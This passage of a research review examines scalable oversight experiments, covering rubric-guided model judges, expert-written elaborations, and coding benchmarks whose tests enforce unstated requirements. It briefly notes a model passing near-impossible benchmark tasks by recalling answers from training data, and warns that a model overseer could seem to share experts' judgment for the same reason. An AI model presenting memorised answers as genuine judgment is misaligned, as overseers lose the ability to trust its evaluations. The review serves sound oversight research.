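Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways: the instruction was complex; the worse answer looked better because it was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident; or models judging the pair made at least two kinds of reasoning error. This selection helps explain why two of the judges did worse than chance without a rubric.

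A hypothetical example shows how selection can inflate the gain. Suppose a judge is right about 800 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, and a rubric corrects 140 of its 200 errors without causing any new ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 94%, a gain of 14 points. If the researchers had kept all 200 pairs the judge got wrong but only 200 of those it got right, the same rubric would have raised accuracy from 50% to 85%, a gain of 35 points.

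With the rubric, 30% of the errors remain in both cases. So if the selected errors are typical, selection inflates the gain in points but doesn't change the share of errors that remain. The selected errors in RubricBench are probably not typical, because the selection favoured polished answers that broke an instruction, and a checklist based on the instruction is well suited to catching those. One of the reasoning errors that qualified a pair was also losing track of the instruction's constraints. The rubrics would probably correct a smaller share of the errors in a random sample from the same collections.

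### Experts who preferred a model's rubric

Human-written rubrics are not always good. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark for AI systems that write long reports on research questions. Five experts each compared reports on five questions and then ranked three rubrics for each question. People wrote one of the rubrics for an earlier benchmark, OpenScholar. A model wrote another from its own knowledge, and the researchers' automated method produced the third by merging points from several reports.

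The automated rubric won 70% of its 50 pairings, the model's rubric 40% and the human-written one 28%. The experts rated the quality of the rubrics, including their usability and coverage of important content, but Hwang and colleagues did not test which rubric led to the best verdicts. A list compiled from several full reports has an advantage in coverage, while RubricBench's annotators aimed to include only essential conditions. The two results are compatible because a rubric can look thorough and still lead a judge to the wrong answer.

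The study also shows that people and models can appear to disagree because they are answering different questions. The model judge scored each report by how many of the rubric's points it covered. These scores matched the experts' overall preferences in only about 25% of comparisons, with ties allowed. But when the experts rated whether each report covered everything they expected, agreement rose to 58–60%. The reports, the experts and the model's scores were the same in both comparisons.

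The choice of experts also matters. The model's overall scores agreed with the experts' preferences in 65% of comparisons when the questions were close to the experts' fields, but in 57% when the experts had written the questions themselves on subjects they knew intimately. A sandwiching study that used people with only general training in a field as its reference might therefore overestimate how closely a model judge matches expert judgment. This evidence is weak because it covers only 60 comparisons in the first setting and 75 in the second. The experts who wrote their own questions also knew exactly what they meant, so private intent could explain some of the difference.

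### Judges too weak to use the criteria

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used newer judges than RubricBench and found that they also had the wrong default. A model wrote the missing section of a research paper, and GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 compared it with the original section. Without a rubric, these judges preferred the model's version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. With model-generated rubrics, the model's version always scored higher.

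Before tuning, such rubrics tended to list the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section scored well if it summarised the whole paper. Li and colleagues had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics over several rounds to find rubrics that favoured the human original. The new criteria rewarded a section for serving its own purpose and leaving out details that belonged elsewhere. Experienced researchers follow this convention without needing to state it, and strong models could apply it once it was written down.

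No human wrote these rubrics. The researchers chose them because they favoured human writing, so the higher scores for the human sections are not independent evidence that those sections were better. Comparing how different judges used the tuned rubrics is more informative. On stories and Wikipedia articles, the weakest of the four judges, Qwen3.5-27B, was the only one to give model-written text a higher average score than expert text. On paper sections, all four favoured the expert text.

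Every judge had the same kind of written standard, so the weak judge, Qwen, probably failed because it lacked skill. Or it may not have understood the criteria, which were tuned with a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.1. The criteria did work with GPT-5.6, but that is also a strong model. Having Qwen apply each criterion to simple examples, as in the comprehension test for human overseers, would help distinguish the two explanations.

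### Criteria and reference answers

Some evaluations give the judge an expert's reference answer, which supplies knowledge as well as requirements. An overseer who read a pharmacist's summary of the stroke trial would learn that both measures should appear and that the absolute reduction is 0.8 points. Researchers could separate these effects by giving judges the criteria, the reference answer, both or neither. This would still separate them less well than a comparison using a domain briefing, because a reference answer reveals some of the requirements by example.

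In a related comparison, Li and colleagues varied whether the model writing the rubric could see the expert's text. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the expert's average lead on papers held back from tuning was 1.79 points when the rubric writer had not seen the text and 2.49 when it had. With Muse Spark as the judge, the lead grew from 1.35 to 2.51. Seeing the text may have helped the model write better criteria, or may have led it to write criteria that described that particular text.

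Legal exams provide some evidence that criteria add something a reference answer lacks. Nagl describes a study in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam. All the graders had the model solution, but none had a scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. The extremes among 15 grades will be further apart than two typical grades, but this is still a wide range given that everyone had the solution. Nagl also reports that binding grading sheets, which fix the value of each part of a solution, narrow the spread.

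A reference answer can also make a judge too strict. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible and consistently argued solution wrong just because it differs from the model solution. An overseer given one pharmacist's summary might make this mistake by rejecting a different summary that correctly expresses the benefit as the number of patients who must take the drug to prevent one stroke. Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders on defensible alternatives, so the size of this problem is unknown.

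### Judges who read the same standard differently

Even a long written standard leaves room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, and had them judge whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%.

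Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, or 72% on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Taken together, the judges flagged 40% of the responses, so two judges who flagged responses at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time (0.40² + 0.60²). Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

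A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more than chance.

The researchers attributed most of the disagreements to different readings of the specification, not to oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. The judge model o3 accepted it because everything in it was accurate. Claude rejected it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. Both judges knew what the curriculum omitted but disagreed about whether an omission can make a response inaccurate. The clinic's overseer and pharmacist disagree in the same way about a summary that gives only the relative risk.

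The kappa would probably be higher for ordinary requests, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring two values into conflict. A general specification also leaves more to interpretation than criteria written for one task. In Nagl's survey of legal grading, a task-specific rubric was the most effective way to bring model judges into agreement with human graders. But the studies behind that finding used different human references and rarely reported how much the human graders agreed with each other. Nagl also cites evidence that human raters interpret the same criteria differently.

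## Applying the designs to software and other long tasks

A one-page trial summary leaves few enough points open for an overseer to check in one sitting, but a program that takes hours or days to write leaves many more. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived full requirements documents from 480 existing programs and cut each down to a short request. The requests average 276 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the full documents 6,764, about 25 times as many. The longest document has 43,990 tokens, and few overseers would read an elaboration that long before they started judging.

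Some points also come up only partway through the task. Suppose the clinic asks a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code over many steps, to build a website where patients book appointments. The request does not say whether patients need an account. If the agent adds accounts, somebody has to decide whether a parent can book for a child, and if it doesn't, somebody has to decide how patients prove who they are when they cancel. An elaboration written at the start would have to cover both versions, although only one will be built.

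Early choices constrain later ones. If an overseer approves compulsory accounts and the experts wanted none, they may later disagree about the login page, the reminder emails and the cancellation form. A final count would then include three or more disagreements that all came from one difference in defaults.

### A staged version

A staged version of the two designs could deal with these problems, though none of the studies below ran one. Researchers would choose a few checkpoints in advance, such as the requirements document, the technical design, the first working version and the finished site. Before each checkpoint, experts would see the work approved so far but not the new work. They would list the points now open and a default for each, and the researchers would lock the lists. The elaboration for that checkpoint would cover only those points.

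Every overseer should judge the same recorded work and then continue from a version that the experts have approved. If overseers' verdicts steered the agent, overseers in different arms would be judging different websites by the second checkpoint. The drawback is that an overseer's early mistakes don't affect the later work. A smaller group could steer the agent to the end without correction, which would show how much one early misreading affects the rest of the task.

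Expert time is the main resource these designs require. Suppose that at each checkpoint three experts spend half an hour each listing defaults, two spend half an hour each turning the lists into an elaboration and a briefing, and four others spend an hour each on reference verdicts. That makes 6.5 hours per checkpoint, 26 hours for a project with four checkpoints and 520 hours for 20 projects. Judging only the finished work would take 6.5 hours per project, or 130 hours for all 20. Adding overseers doesn't increase the expert hours as long as they all judge the same work. But if 100 overseers each steered their own website, the four experts would need 400 hours in total to judge the final versions for a single project.

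Experts can save time by writing the conventions for a type of website once, then adding only what is specific to each project. They could also leave out requirements that seldom matter. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different types of missing information affect success on coding tasks, in order to train a model to ask more useful questions. Similar measurements could help experts choose what to include in a short elaboration.

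### Steering a model with structured questions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* tested a method that also works in stages but gets the requirements from the user instead of experts. The user, a non-expert who sets the goal, sends a short request for a website, and an evaluator compares the model's requirements document with what the user wanted. The researchers judged the document because reviewing a whole codebase takes more expertise and makes it harder to tell coding mistakes from misunderstood requirements.

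Before writing the document, the model divides the project into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as speed, business rules and user experience. It works through the smaller branches one at a time, mostly asking the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each branch, the model summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them.

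The researchers needed to know what each user wanted, so they had models write detailed requirements documents for real websites and treated each document as a user's hidden intent. In 37 test cases, DeepSeek-R1 played a non-expert with that intent, and another model scored the result by the share of hidden requirements it satisfied. The researchers compared the structured questions with free-form conversation and with coding tools that wrote the document without asking anything.

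| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The 54% improvement in the abstract is Gemini's relative gain over its score with free-form conversation, which was the lowest in the table. Compared with the tool that asked nothing, Gemini's relative gain was 19% and Claude's was less than 4%. Some of the averages are hard to reconcile with the scores for the five branches. With GPT-5, structured questions beat conversation by 8 to 13 points on every branch but by 17 points overall, which no fixed weighting of the branches could produce. With a simple average of the branches, Gemini's gain is 31% instead of 54%.

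The method addresses task interpretation, mainly the part that comes from private intent. In a published case that shows its limits, a real user wanted a tool to monitor a website's speed. When the model asked what should count as slow and how sensitive the alerts should be, the user chose "recommended" both times, so the model's defaults settled both questions. The document then satisfied the hidden requirement for a web interface but missed those for a command-line tool and for access by other programs. Some of the options also explained technical terms, so the user received some knowledge through the questions.

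The study doesn't test the other source of the gap, because the user never has to find an error in the document or the website. No experts answered the questions either, so there is no expert score to put in the formula for the share of the gap remaining. With a perfect score instead, 64% of the gap between the coding tool and the ceiling would remain for GPT-5 and 95% for Claude. Those shares are likely too high, because an expert would probably not satisfy every hidden requirement.

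Using models in place of people makes the results less certain. DeepSeek-R1 gave the human annotators' answer 68% of the time, though two annotators agreed with each other only 72% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude could not play the non-expert because they failed to answer "don't know" or "don't care" as a non-expert would. Any study that uses a strong model as its overseer could have the same problem. Three model judges agreed on 87% to 90% of evaluations, but nobody reported how often human experts agreed with them. One human non-expert also used the system on 10 cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

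The researchers then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. Rewarding it for drawing fewer "don't care" answers from users raised its score from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the hidden intent raised the score to 55.9%, but that version relies on the evaluator during training, which Cotra wanted sandwiching to avoid.

### Coding tests that enforce unstated requirements

Coding benchmarks show how often a written task leaves out something that its scoring requires. In SWE-bench, an agent receives a report of a bug or missing feature in a real software project and has to change the code. The agent succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which experts screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

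In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% and checked functions that the description did not mention in 18.8%. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous defects. Unstated requirements therefore affected about 75 tasks, which is more than half of a sample chosen for its difficulty but 15% of the whole benchmark.

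One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects. The tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. Another task's description mentioned one bug, but its tests covered three.

Few experts would share these defaults. An experienced programmer could not guess the function's name either, so the gap between experts and non-experts would be small. Sandwiching is concerned with requirements that experts infer and non-experts do not. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, separates requirements that are stated, implicit but inferable, and impossible to infer, and treats the last kind as a fault in the prompt. It uses agents' attempts at a task to decide what they could have inferred, so it can misclassify a clear requirement if all the agents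 misread the task in the same way. In a sandwiching study, experts' locked lists would be a better check.

Memorisation can hide the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software introduced it. A model overseer could similarly appear to share the experts' defaults because their answers were in its training data.

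OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 (34.1%). Only some of the defects concern unstated requirements.

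| Defect | What goes wrong | Unstated requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce details of the implementation that the prompt omits | Yes |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits requirements that the tests enforce and a reader could not reasonably infer | Yes |
| Misleading prompt | It points towards the wrong behaviour | No, the prompt misstates the requirement |
| Low-coverage tests | They let incomplete work pass | No, the tests miss a requirement |

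The engineers judged low coverage to be the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. If each task has one main defect, the other three kinds account for 24.7% and 23.3%, so the two reviews differed mostly on low coverage. These figures include misleading prompts, so the share with an unstated requirement as the main defect is lower. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit, which found that ambiguity or overly narrow tests made 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

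### Results with and without written requirements

*SWE-Bench Pro* had these defects even though every task came with something like an elaboration. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had people list the requirements for each task and, where relevant, name the functions that the tests would call. They then compared how two models performed with and without these additions.

| Model | With requirements and function names | Description only | Points lost |
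|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% | 14.5 |

Removing the additions cut success by about two-thirds, but not all of that drop comes from task interpretation. The writers based the requirements on the tests and the reference solution, so a requirement could specify something as arbitrary as the exact wording of an error message. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. Where that is the cause, the agents did acceptable work that the tests wrongly failed.

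The additions also contain knowledge. In the published example, the agent has to add Google Books as a source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. One requirement is to save nothing when a search returns more than one match, which the client could have decided differently. Another gives the format of an internal web address that the agent would not otherwise know, and others name the files to change. The last two kinds are facts about the existing system, so they belong in a briefing. No agents received only the facts, so the 17.5 points cannot be divided between interpretation and knowledge.

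### Hiding details and restoring them

Other researchers remove details from a complete task and then let the agent ask for them. The formula for the share of the gap remaining also applies to these experiments if the agent's score on the complete task replaces the experts' score. Subtracting the result from one gives the share of the loss that the agent recovers by asking.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the 500 SWE-bench Verified descriptions into summaries that should not give an agent enough information to solve the task. Agents worked from the full description, the summary alone, or the summary plus up to three exchanges with a simulated user who had the full description.

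With questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full-description performance and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89%. These percentages are not shares of the loss recovered. An agent that scores 50% with the full description and 40% with questions reaches 80% on this measure, even if it scores 39% without asking anything. But the largest relative improvement from asking was 74%, which sets a limit. A model at 80% of its full score must have scored at least 0.80 / 1.74 = 0.46 of it without asking, so the share recovered is at most

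(0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.63

The same calculation gives at most 77% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that model's score without questions comes from only 100 tasks.

The simulated user could also say which files needed changing, which an agent can find out by reading the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks where it obtained this information and 38% of the others. The information is more like a briefing on the code than a requirement, so the difference suggests that knowledge of the code also mattered. But the agents decided when to ask, and the tasks where they asked may have been easier.

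In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) report scores that allow a direct calculation. They removed one or two details from tasks that required agents to use several software tools, and counted a success if at least one of three attempts worked. The arrows show how the scores changed when agents could ask a simulated user questions.

| Model | Complete task | One detail removed | Loss recovered | Two details removed | Loss recovered |
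|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% → 73.7% | 33% | 38.7% → 80.6% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% → 71.1% | 42% | 43.5% → 72.6% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% → 68.4% | 43% | 40.3% → 77.4% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% → 76.3% | 75% | 35.5% → 67.7% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% → 63.2% | 26% | 38.7% → 66.1% | 50% |

Asking recovered between a quarter and three-quarters of the loss. These shares are imprecise because the percentages imply only 38 tasks with one detail removed and 62 with two. The first three models in the table have perfect scores because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that each of them had solved at least once. Those models would probably fail some of the tasks in new attempts, so the table overstates their loss and understates the share recovered. Agents had also always failed half of the altered tasks without the missing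 information, so an ordinary omission would probably lower scores less.

Deleting a detail from a task can create a different task instead of an incomplete one. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", a list of every user is the right answer. Pu and colleagues excluded such cases, which made up 18 of 233 candidates in one of their collections. A sandwiching study that deletes details from its tasks needs the same check, because an overseer who approved the full list would have interpreted the task correctly.

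Agents do not always use the requirements they obtain. In ICAE-Bench, GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden requirements by asking than Claude Opus 4.8 did (73.7% against 69.6%), but passed slightly fewer tests (37.2% against 38.2%). Peng and colleagues also added the answers to the short request before the agent began, and four of the six models still did worse than with the full document, which organises the requirements. In the staged design, overseers receive the elaboration in instalments, so at each checkpoint they should get one updated document with all the requirements still in force.

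### From doing the work to judging it

These coding experiments measure the agent that does the work, while sandwiching measures the person who judges it. A missing requirement can affect the two differently. An agent that does not know whether the clinic wants compulsory accounts has to choose, and may choose correctly by luck. Seeing the finished login page may prompt an overseer to ask whether patients should need an account. But if the page works well, the overseer may approve it without realising there was a choice. The shares in the table therefore cannot be used as estimates for overseers.

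The materials may carry over better than the numbers. Researchers could collect programs that agents wrote without being given the requirements, along with some that met them, and show both to people who cannot code well. The five arms would stay the same, with the requirements as the elaboration and facts about the existing code as the briefing. A program that saves the first of several Google Books matches would test whether overseers know the requirement, while one that tries to save nothing in that case but contains a coding error would test whether they can check that the code meets it. The benchmark's tests could supply part of the reference after engineers removed any that enforce details no expert would infer.

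Overseers would also need a way to say that they cannot decide without asking the client. If they had to accept or reject everything, researchers would count a justified doubt as an error. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents incomplete instructions and scores them against the full requirements, but it records requests for clarification separately because waiting for an answer can be right. Overseers may need encouragement to say that they cannot decide. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents almost never asked questions unless told to, and one model, Qwen 3 Coder, asked none even when the prompt said that its success depended on having all the details.
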